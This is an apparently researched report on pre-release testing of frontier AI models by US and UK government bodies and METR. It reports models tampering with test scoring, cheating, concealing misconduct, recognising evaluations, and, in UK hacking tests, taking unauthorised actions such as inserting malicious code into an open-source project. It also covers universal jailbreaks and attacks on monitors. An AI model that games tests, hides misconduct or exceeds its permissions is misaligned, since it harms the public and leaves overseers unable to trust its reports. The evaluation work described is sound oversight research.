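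The limits lasted 13 days. CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source said the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, which followed on 9 July. A White House official rejected that description, telling Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decided the timing and scope of their releases.

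### The dispute over partner lists

In mid-July the government launched Gold Eagle, the kind of clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the June order had called for. CNBC then reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Gold Eagle would also give the White House control over which companies got new models early. The Next Web interpreted this to mean that the Glasswing and Daybreak partner lists now needed government approval (*The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*). But a White House official told CNBC that the government did not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that participation was "voluntary".

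It was probably too early to treat the change as settled. Quartz (2026), summarising the same CNBC report, wrote that the administration was "moving to take control" of these decisions. The official's denial concerned only releases, so it did not rule out government control over the choice of early partners. In June, officials had already exercised some control over both. Lutnick had attached a list of permitted Mythos 5 users to his letter, and Altman had described approvals for individual customers.

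### The August framework

The order's 60-day period ended on 1 August. On 4 August officials presented the finished framework to Meta and other companies at the White House. They didn't publish it, so outsiders know its terms only from people who attended or heard about the briefings.

Nolan (2026) pieced together the framework's reported contents in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. The framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told her that officials had not clearly defined either condition. Developers can submit a model for up to 30 days of review by several agencies, which want it as close to launch-ready as possible. The government therefore tests nearly the same model that customers will get, but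 if it finds a problem, the developer has little time to fix it without delaying the launch.

During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment where all access is logged. Employees also face limits on using it, though the reports don't specify whose employees. Nolan thought this meant the developer's own staff. If she is right, the framework would restrict a company's internal use of a model before release, which most outside testing does not.

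The framework leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported an explicit statement that nothing in the framework restricts these models after release. Their developers therefore avoid a review, but some worry that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". The exclusion is hard to justify on safety grounds. A company can switch off a closed model if someone finds a dangerous jailbreak, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied. A pre-release check is therefore more valuable for open models. However, the US government has little influence over Chinese developers such as Alibaba, which make many of the strongest open models.

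Companies received a draft of the framework and sent back edits, but at the August meeting officials did not let them scan or photograph the final version, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September. The final version had no process for telling the public about real-world incidents caused by unreleased models, even though OpenAI had confirmed in July that its models, reportedly including an unreleased one, had hacked into another company, Hugging Face.

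Critics disagreed about whether the framework was too weak or too strong. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it a "de facto licensing regime". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that "secret, voluntary rules" could not regulate such an important technology (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy favoured the biggest developers, since officials had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the discussions (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*).

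### What has happened since

The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Because the framework is unpublished and the benchmark is classified, outsiders can't easily tell which models the NSA has designated or how long the reviews have taken.

In October, Liu argued in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the NSA's director had too much unchecked authority. The director sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the process can catch a mistake. Liu pointed out that the government had no public criteria for trusted partners. She recommended that federally funded research centres check the assessments and that NIST publish the criteria.

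The companies' later programmes suggest that the companies now choose the partners. On 6 October Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, through which security teams apply for one of three levels of access, and moved Glasswing's members into it. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the model as available to organisations vetted through the company's own programmes. OpenAI has pledged $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access over six months, and its *Daybreak* invites local governments, community banks and others to register their interest with the company.

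None of these descriptions mentions government approval. In June and July, both companies had disclosed the government's role. OpenAI said it had told officials about its partners, and Anthropic credited "the US government’s approval" when some organisations regained access to Mythos 5. Their later silence suggests that the companies were again making most of the choices themselves, but this is weak evidence because the framework could require them to keep the government's role confidential.

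### Cooperation and pressure

These arrangements can be read as the White House describes them, as voluntary cooperation over models that everyone involved considers risky. The order disclaims any licensing power. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview two months before the order existed, so it didn't need government prompting to be cautious with a strong hacking model. A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on GPT-5.6 since before the action against Anthropic. Google reported in July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. Anthropic objected to the June directive but wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

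The other reading is that companies cooperate because they have seen what can happen if they don't. The directive of 12 June was a legal order backed by criminal penalties, so the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was not voluntary. Anthropic's earlier cooperation did not protect it. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, but the Commerce Department acted against the model three days after the launch. Some officials talked as if they could veto releases. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. In August a source told Axios that the framework relied on companies wanting to stay in the government's "good graces".

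Anthropic's case may be a poor guide to how the government would treat other developers, since one on better terms with the administration might have expected gentler treatment. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, described the government as singling out Anthropic to show its power.

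But OpenAI could have felt pressure even without expecting the same treatment. It received its request while its main competitor's best public model was offline by government order. OpenAI accepted the limits, but wrote that such a process should not become the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders. It said it went along because this was "the strongest path to broader availability". OpenAI evidently believed that refusing could have delayed GPT-5.6 by more than the 13 days it lost by agreeing.

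## Access for the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), founded by then prime minister Rishi Sunak in November 2023, tests frontier models for the British government. The government has no legal power to demand models or delay their release, so the institute depends on developers, most of them American, to provide models voluntarily. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cites Bloomberg's description of the institute as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world.

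### The Bletchley promise

On 2 November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Sunak announced that a group of governments and developers had agreed to work together on testing new models before and after release. The developers included Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The agreement wasn't legally binding, and it didn't specify how long before release testers would get a model or what they could do with it.

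In February 2024 UK AISI reported that it had begun testing advanced systems before their release. But in April Politico reported that most of the leading developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, had not yet given the institute pre-release access. Google DeepMind had come closest to doing so.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before release was a nice idea but very difficult to carry out. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected that companies could not go through separate procedures in every country and said Meta dealt mainly with the American institute.

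Clark had a point. Developers often change a model until shortly before launch, so an early test may miss problems in the final version. Clegg's objection was weaker, because the British and American institutes had agreed on 2 April to test models jointly and share access to them. A company could therefore have hoped to satisfy both governments with one arrangement.

The institute's first published results fit Politico's account. According to UK AISI's *Fourth progress report*, from May 2024, the results came from models that were already public when the institute tested them that April. The institute may still have had earlier access to models, because a developer can allow a test without allowing publication of the results.

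In June 2024 Anthropic disclosed that UK AISI had tested a near-final version of the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet and shared its results with the American institute. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, inferred that the access had been as shallow as possible, since Anthropic would have mentioned anything deeper. Anthropic's own researchers had techniques for getting answers the model would normally refuse to give. If the institute lacked those techniques, it could have missed dangerous abilities that users with more time would later find. The post's inference is plausible but unproven, because it rests on what Anthropic left out of a short document.

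### The joint tests of late 2024

The two institutes then tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released that October, and OpenAI's o1, released in December. They called the tests joint, but each team ran its own tests of Claude. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) quotes them describing the work as "separate but complementary tests". Both teams examined hacking, software development and safeguards, but on biology they published only the American results.

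The institutes did not disclose how many days either team had with Claude. In its safety report on o1, OpenAI wrote only that both institutes had tested "a version of the o1 model", which may have differed from the released one.

The o1 results show why a second team can be useful, since either team's hacking results alone could have misled a reader about whether o1 was an advance. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reports that o1 solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges in the American team's tests, while the best comparison model solved 35%. The British team used a different set of challenges, including some it had written itself, and found that o1 did worse than the best comparison model on tasks at the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice". The American team also tested AI development, where o1 was about level with the best comparison model.

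Each company said at launch that two governments had tested its model, but readers had to wait four weeks for the findings on Claude and 13 days for those on o1. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* presented the tests as part of a "continued effort to partner with external experts", and OpenAI used almost the same words in December.

Critics of the companies used the findings once they were published. *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, argued that the Claude results on biology and safeguards revealed "significant shortcomings". Anthropic had therefore accepted some risk of embarrassment by letting the institutes publish.

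### The memorandums

In 2025 the British government signed memorandums of understanding with three developers. None is legally binding, and all cover much more than testing.

The technology department signed the first memorandum, with Anthropic, in February 2025, on the day the institute changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. The two sides agreed to explore how AI could improve public services and scientific research. Anthropic would also share what it was learning about AI's effects on the economy. Anthropic wanted to show officials what Claude could do for government agencies, although the memorandum didn't promise it any contracts.

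OpenAI's memorandum followed in July. Under it, the company would consider investing in British data centres and expanding its London office, and the government would consider using AI in areas such as justice, education and security. OpenAI and the institute also planned a programme for sharing technical information, from which officials would learn more about what the models could do and how they might be misused. Martha Dark of Foxglove, a group that campaigns on technology and human rights, objected that the government's data would be extremely valuable to OpenAI.

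Google DeepMind, which is based in London, made two agreements in December 2025. In a wider partnership with the government, the company agreed to give British scientists priority access to some of its research tools and to open an automated materials laboratory in Britain. In a research memorandum with the institute, it agreed to share proprietary models, data and ideas, and to publish joint work. The research topics included how to monitor a model's reasoning and how AI affects people's emotional wellbeing.

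The research memorandum lets the institute's scientists study a question over several generations of models, rather than only test each model before launch. The company gets help from researchers it doesn't employ. But the institute comes to depend on the company for its research as well as its testing, so it has more to lose by publishing a result the company dislikes.

Microsoft joined them on 5 May 2026, when the institute announced a collaboration on dangerous capabilities, safeguards and society's resilience to AI. CAISI, the American testing centre, announced its own agreement with Microsoft the same day.

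### Finding holes in safeguards

UK AISI also attacks the safeguards that developers build around their models. In September 2025 it described its ongoing voluntary work of this kind with Anthropic and OpenAI, and both companies published their own accounts of it.

Anthropic gave British and American government testers prototypes of the filters that screen users' questions and Claude's answers, along with unprotected versions of the model for comparison. The British team found a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges so that the filters didn't recognise them. Anthropic wrote that it responded by restructuring its safeguards instead of only blocking that jailbreak.

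OpenAI let the institute test the protections against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI supplied models with reduced safeguards and let the testers read the reasoning of the AI system that monitored conversations. The testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, some of which led it to make changes.

Unlike the official summary of the Claude 3.5 Sonnet test, these accounts describe repairs that the developers made because of what the testers found. The accounts come from the companies, which had an interest in describing the work as a success, but admitting that government testers broke a safeguard doesn't obviously make a company look good.

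In July 2026 the institute published early lessons from attacking the monitors that frontier developers use internally to supervise their own AI. This work requires access to more than the model, because it tests the developers' defences against a model that misbehaves.

### Models tested in 2026

UK AISI doesn't publish a complete list of the unreleased models it receives. Its own reports, company statements and news coverage give this partial record for 2026:

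| Model | Developer | What is publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Hacking tests in April of a model that Anthropic withheld from the public |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | Attempts to break its safeguards before the June launch |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Tests in early September, in the week of the launch |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | Not submitted before its launch on 1 September |
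| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic | Tests of a pre-release version before the launch on 9 November |

The April tests covered short hacking puzzles and multi-step simulated attacks. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found continued progress on the puzzles and a significant improvement on the simulations. The institute has tracked AI models' hacking abilities since 2023, so it could compare Mythos Preview with models from several companies. It later reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated attacks.

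Testing can also go wrong. Lagonsin (2026), in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*, described an incident during the institute's hacking tests of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers had switched off the misuse filters and given the models internet access. The institute reviewed 122 runs across seven models and found 19 actions that the tests did not allow. In the most serious case, a model tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project.

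A developer that lets the institute switch off the filters is trusting it to contain the model. If containment fails, members of the public are harmed and news reports name the developer. On 1 October the institute described changes to make its testing more secure and acknowledged that work remained.

The institute disclosed the incident even though it embarrassed the institute and both companies. On 28 September it also reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. If OpenAI and Anthropic still have the right to review such reports before publication, they did not use it to keep these findings secret.

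### The US-first request

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched two versions of one model. Fable 5.1 had the stronger safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5.1 was for vetted users (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that UK AISI had not received Mythos 5.1 before the launch. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests, and it prompted fears of protectionism among American developers.

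The institute could use Fable 5.1 from launch day, like any other customer. It had lost the chance to report problems before the launch and had no access to the version with weaker safeguards. Anthropic had still let an outside evaluator, METR, examine the model.

Anthropic announced that Mythos 5.1 was available only to "a set of US organisations", and that the company was working with the US government to admit more partners in the US and abroad. Those terms excluded foreign organisations generally, so Anthropic may not have singled out the institute. Jones (2026) reported the British government's response in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. The Cabinet Office made no complaint and said that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic".

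The likely reason emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which had also been involved in restricting the launch of GPT-5.6 that June. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

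A senior administration official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. The official said that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. According to Stan, both companies declined to comment, and the White House did not reply to Politico or Bloomberg. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged that it did not have access to Anthropic's model.

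The stated aim is defensible. A model that finds unknown flaws in American software is dangerous if it leaks before anyone has fixed them, and each extra tester adds some risk of a leak. But Britain is one of America's closest intelligence partners, and UK AISI had been testing unreleased American models for more than two years.

The claim of a consistent policy is harder to accept. British and American testers both tested Fable 5 in the weeks before its June launch, and UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in early September. American officials may have finished testing Astra before the British began, which would fit the policy, but no public account establishes the order.

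Reports also differ on which models the request covered. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) linked it to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The companies released all three on 22 September, two days before Politico's report, so the request could have affected their pre-release tests only if the White House made it before the launch.

Politico described a queue in which American testers would go first, rather than a permanent ban on British access. The queue could still have shut the British out in practice, because the American review can last up to 30 days and takes place close to launch. A developer that gave UK AISI the model only after that review would have to postpone its launch or leave the institute very little time for testing.

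### The return of access

The White House changed its position within about three weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give UK AISI early access without upsetting the administration. Butcher (2026) summarised the newspaper's report in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*. According to that summary, the decision covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and followed private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister.

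At first the evidence for this reversal was thin. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report carried by the Straits Times, attributed the news only to the Telegraph. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not immediately responded to Reuters. Permission to share models also didn't require any company to do so.

Better evidence came in December, when UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) mentioned tests of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic launched that model on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so it had resumed giving the institute unreleased models before then. The main evidence that OpenAI and Google DeepMind resumed access is the Telegraph's report.

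### What Britain can offer

A developer that refuses UK AISI access risks bad publicity but no legal penalty, so the institute needs to be useful to the companies. Its work on safeguards is the clearest example. In February 2026 it published an automated method for finding universal jailbreaks that worked against the best-defended AI systems. A developer would much rather learn about such an attack from the institute than from criminals. The institute also works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which knows about threats that a private company may not see.

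The institute's approval can also help a company win over customers and foreign governments. The institute belongs to an international network of government testers and has agreements with several counterparts, including those of Australia and France, so a good result may reassure officials in other countries. Its willingness to publish bad results also makes its good ones more believable.

The memorandums also offer companies commercial benefits that have little to do with safety, such as a closer relationship with a government that buys a lot of software. These benefits could make access last longer, because a company that wants to sell to British ministries has a reason to stay on good terms with British testers. They could also weaken the testing, if ministers wanted a company to build a new data centre and preferred that the institute not embarrass it. None of the institute's published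 work shows this happening, but outsiders would struggle to detect it.

Britain may one day be able to offer developers more than favours. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has pledged to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to pursue common safety standards. Butcher reported in October that Narayan was about to warn that frontier developers could not be left to regulate themselves. A company that expects British or international rules has a reason to cooperate while officials are still deciding what to require.

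In September 2026, these benefits mattered less to the companies than a request from Washington. Anthropic had seen in June that the US government could force two of its models offline in a single evening, and Britain had no comparable power. If the Telegraph's account is right, access returned because a British minister persuaded the White House, not because the institute offered the companies better terms.

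## METR's tests of individual models

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. Unlike the British and American government testers, it has no public contracts or classified expertise to offer in return for access. It began as ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center, another non-profit, and became independent in December 2023, according to METR's *Updates*.

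METR mostly tests what AI agents can do without human help, and two abilities especially concern it. An AI that could do the work of AI researchers might greatly speed up the development of more powerful models. An AI that could get money and computers and avoid being shut down could keep running outside anyone's control, a scenario METR calls rogue replication.

### Money and free tokens

METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, including payment for testing their models. It also can't take donations from employees of frontier developers or donations made at their direction. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, so METR is turning down money.

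METR is funded mainly by donations from foundations and individuals. Its supporters include the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the UK AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

However, METR does accept free use of models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Developers measure and charge for use in tokens, which are small chunks of text. METR uses its free tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it allowed up to 32 million tokens for each attempt at a task and checked 385 attempts for cheating. Those attempts could have used as many as 12 billion tokens in total, although some probably stopped well before the limit.

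Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR easily meets the financial part of this standard, but the operational part is harder to meet because METR can't test an unreleased model unless the developer provides it.

METR also hires people from the companies it studies. In late 2025 it recruited an economist who had most recently worked at OpenAI. Former employees know how a developer works, but they may still have friends or shares there. METR's policy is to reduce such conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports.

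### Whose models METR has tested

METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and September 2026. METR labels 12 of them as partnerships with developers. OpenAI's models appear in nine of those 12 and Anthropic's in five, with two reports covering both companies.

The other three reports cover models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, which were not involved. METR didn't need their permission because anyone can download these models.

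No report on the list covers a model from Google, Meta, xAI, Microsoft or Amazon. However, METR measured Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and xAI's Grok 4 in mid-2025, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). It has also worked with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments, and Google and Meta took part in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined whole companies.

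The list also understates METR's work with Anthropic. It has no report on an Anthropic model between April 2025 and September 2026, but METR measured several Claude models in that time and reviewed Anthropic's own risk reports. The gap was partly METR's choice. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) announced a plan to assess each company as a whole instead of focusing on single models.

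### GPT-4 and Claude, March 2023

METR's first tests, run under its earlier name, ARC Evals, looked for early signs of rogue replication in GPT-4 and Claude. OpenAI gave the testers several early versions of GPT-4, but not the final one, and did not let them fine-tune the model. OpenAI did not say how long they had to test it. These models did not write hidden reasoning before they answered, so access to the raw chain of thought was not yet an issue. The testers concluded that the versions they tested could not yet replicate and survive on their own.

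In 2024 METR said that it had not audited either model or provided meaningful oversight. It had worked under non-disclosure agreements, without the access it needed for a proper evaluation, and had no formal commitments of access from developers. METR wanted to dispel the idea that it had an official role at the leading companies and that it would warn the public if it saw something alarming.

### From o3 to GPT-5.6 Sol

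Access was still brief in early 2025. For GPT-4.5, released that February, METR received an earlier version of the model a week before the launch. The terms of the next four OpenAI tests appear in OpenAI's safety report on o3, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) and METR's own reports on the two later models:

| Model and date | Time | Versions | Raw chain of thought | Information from OpenAI | Approval of METR's text |
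|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, April 2025 | 15 days | Early versions of o3 and the smaller o4-mini | Apparently not shared | Some internal test results, with help interpreting them | Not stated by OpenAI |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Three weeks | The version that reasons before answering | Shared for some tests | All the key background METR asked for | OpenAI reviewed the report, and METR removed some details |
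| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | Two weeks | An early version and the final one | Shared for some tests | Answers to a checklist, plus some confidential details | OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve it |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Not stated by METR | The final version and a "railfree" one, probably with reduced safeguards | Shared | Answers to a questionnaire, test scores and reports of internal incidents | OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve it |

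METR's main measurement in these tests is the time horizon. METR gives a model many tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. It then fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a person two hours, even if the model finishes in ten minutes.

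METR estimated o3's time horizon at about 1 hour 30 minutes. It also caught o3 cheating in about 1% of its attempts. In one task, o3 was supposed to make a piece of code run faster. In 5 of 24 attempts, it tampered with the scoring instead, for example by altering the timer so that the code seemed to take almost no time.

METR did not think o3 posed significant catastrophic risks. But a model that can cheat to raise its score might also be able to lower it on purpose, which is called sandbagging. METR saw no sign of this in o3's outputs, though any evidence might have been visible only in the model's reasoning.

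To address this problem in its GPT-5 test, METR used another AI model to search the records of 789 attempts for signs of sandbagging, and found no clear evidence of it. METR's staff also read some of the reasoning themselves and found that GPT-5 sometimes recognised that it was being tested, and in one case correctly identified the exact test.

OpenAI also answered METR's new "assurance checklist", confirming, for example, that it had not directly trained GPT-5 to hide misaligned reasoning and that it knew of no evidence contradicting METR's main results. METR tentatively concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to make AI researchers more than ten times faster, to seriously mislead them about its abilities, to sabotage AI development or to replicate on its own. METR expected this to remain true after some further development. GPT-5's time horizon was about 2 hours 15 minutes.

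Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, said greater access and better methods made this evaluation more meaningful than earlier ones, according to Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*. METR has a reason to praise companies that give it more access, but the reasoning records and OpenAI's answers support her claim, because both addressed weaknesses METR had identified in the o3 test.

METR's published log of its access to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how little of the allotted time may be useful. METR received an early version on 4 November and a later one on 7 November, which OpenAI confirmed as final on 11 November. The next day, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the results and said METR should ideally repeat its tests. Two days later, METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report. METR concluded that the model was a low-risk improvement on GPT-5, with a time horizon of about 2 hours 40 minutes.

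By June 2026 METR had better access but much more trouble measuring the model. In its summary of the GPT-5.6 Sol test, METR (2026) reported that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. The result depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | About 11 hours |
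| Discard those attempts | 71 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement, and it could not use them to check one of its own forecasts. In November 2025, it had projected that OpenAI's models would reach a time horizon of at most about 13 and a half hours by April 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon may have been slightly below that or far above it.

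METR nevertheless concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. It relied on the long-term trend and on test scores that OpenAI had supplied, so its conclusion depended partly on the company whose model it was evaluating. METR also judged that the model fell short of "Critical", the top risk level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) made the stronger claim that the model was also below "High", the next level down.

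METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected the model concealing misconduct and had told METR about it. METR thought OpenAI would therefore probably also notice something worse, such as systematic attempts to gain power. But METR warned that if a later model misbehaved less, it might only have learned to avoid detection. An ordinary test before release can't determine whether this has happened, because the tester would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

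In September 2026, Anthropic gave METR 10 business days to test Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, and METR received no payment (METR, 2026). METR looked only at whether AI was dramatically speeding up Anthropic's research. It did not try to assess the model's alignment or check whether Anthropic had followed its own safety policy.

### Who approves the reports

METR writes in its reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol that it had an informal understanding with OpenAI about what the company's approval covered. OpenAI would check for confidential information and leave METR's conclusions about risk alone. The reviews did not lead METR to change its conclusions or tone. METR could also freely publish any part of its work that relied only on information that had since become public.

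OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, so METR cautioned readers not to treat the reports as "robust formal oversight". METR still thought companies could reasonably ask to review them, and it preferred to try new kinds of testing without the friction of a formal oversight relationship.

Lucas Sato, who works at METR, described in an online comment roughly what METR had removed from its GPT-5 report. The removals were details of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report that METR had sent OpenAI six days before the launch. None of them affected METR's conclusions.

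For Claude Opus 5.5, METR wrote the first draft of the text that Anthropic printed in its own safety report. Anthropic could review and edit the draft, and METR signed off on the final version. In principle, a right to edit is broader than a right to check for secrets, but METR could have refused to put its name to a version it disagreed with.

Nobody knows how well these arrangements would hold up after a bad result. METR did not conclude that any of the four OpenAI models in the table posed a catastrophic risk, so OpenAI never had to decide whether to honor an informal understanding when doing so would allow a damaging report to be published.

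METR's current principles for working with companies partly address this problem. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes how they worked in practice. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could reveal that it had done so and whether the missing material was important to the findings. METR used this right to tell readers that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, though they still couldn't examine that evidence.

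### Keeping companies' secrets

METR sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality to prevent leaks. Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers testing it can see its output. New employees practise handling sensitive questions in mock interviews.

Under the rules, staff should not confirm that METR lacks access to a model, because a listener could use such answers to work out which models it can access. They should also be careful about forecasting on public prediction markets when they may have inside knowledge.

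METR had two security incidents in the first half of 2026. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and spent a substantial amount of credits. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believed the attackers had accessed no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security.

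The confidentiality rules also limit what METR's staff can tell the public. Staff may not use non-public information when commenting on a developer, and they should avoid sweeping statements, such as that no company is close to a certain ability. A researcher who saw that a company was careless could not mention it in an interview. The public would have to wait for an official report, which the company might have a right to review.

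### What a short test can support

Critics can reasonably object that these tests can't support strong conclusions, because access lasted only a few weeks and a company that disliked METR's findings could decline to give it the next model. None of the testing periods that METR or OpenAI disclosed for these models reached the 20 business days that the EU's code treats as appropriate for most evaluations. Even the three weeks for GPT-5 contained only about 15 business days.

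In January 2025, METR itself argued that testing models before release was not an adequate way to manage AI risks. After testing GPT-5, it noted that if it had found a serious danger, the best time to act would already have passed, because thieves could have stolen the model before its release and OpenAI's own staff could have been using it for months.

METR has better evidence for its conclusions in 2026 than it had in 2023. It has gone from testing early versions of GPT-4 to testing the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, with access to the model's raw reasoning and information about internal incidents. This access rules out some mistakes, such as testing a much weaker model than the one the company releases, but it helps less with questions that only the company can answer. For example, METR assumed that OpenAI's assurances about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max were true without independently verifying them.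 If OpenAI had been wrong about how it trained the model, METR's conclusion could have been wrong too.

More time would not remove every difficulty. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. She wrote that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI might try to undermine human control, and that training may simply teach models to do well on the existing tests. Companies also don't make structured safety claims that an outsider could clearly prove or disprove.

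METR's access became less fragile in late 2026. In October Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access, and on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the agreements but objected that they fell short of Sam Altman's promise of employee-level access.

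## METR's assessments of whole companies

Developers let AI agents work on company code and computers, where a misbehaving agent could do damage that no customer would see. METR planned to assess whole companies to cover such risks. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes the aim as producing the first comprehensive, industry-wide assessments of the near-term risk that people lose control of frontier AI.

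### The pilot of February and March 2026

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's first assessment of whole companies, a pilot covering 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR published the results in May as the *Frontier Risk Report*.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought, so METR could study models that customers didn't have yet and might never get. METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges to judge what AI agents could do, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). The challenges ranged from hacking METR's own systems to working out how to imitate sunlight.

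The companies also told METR how their staff used and monitored AI agents, what the models could do and how fast they were improving. METR used some of this information to answer questions it could not settle by testing the models. For example, it learned enough about the models' design to conclude that none of the companies' best models could work through a long chain of reasoning without writing it down. A monitor that read what an agent wrote therefore had a good chance of detecting an elaborate plan. An outsider with ordinary access could have seen the models write out their reasoning, but could not have known that they needed to.

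On other points METR relied on the companies' word, including their statements that they had not deliberately trained the reasoning to look readable.

Separately, according to METR, Anthropic and OpenAI each hosted outsiders for about three weeks to test their internal monitoring. Anthropic hosted one tester from METR, and OpenAI hosted one from METR and one from the research group Redwood Research.

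After gathering its evidence, METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report within those limits.

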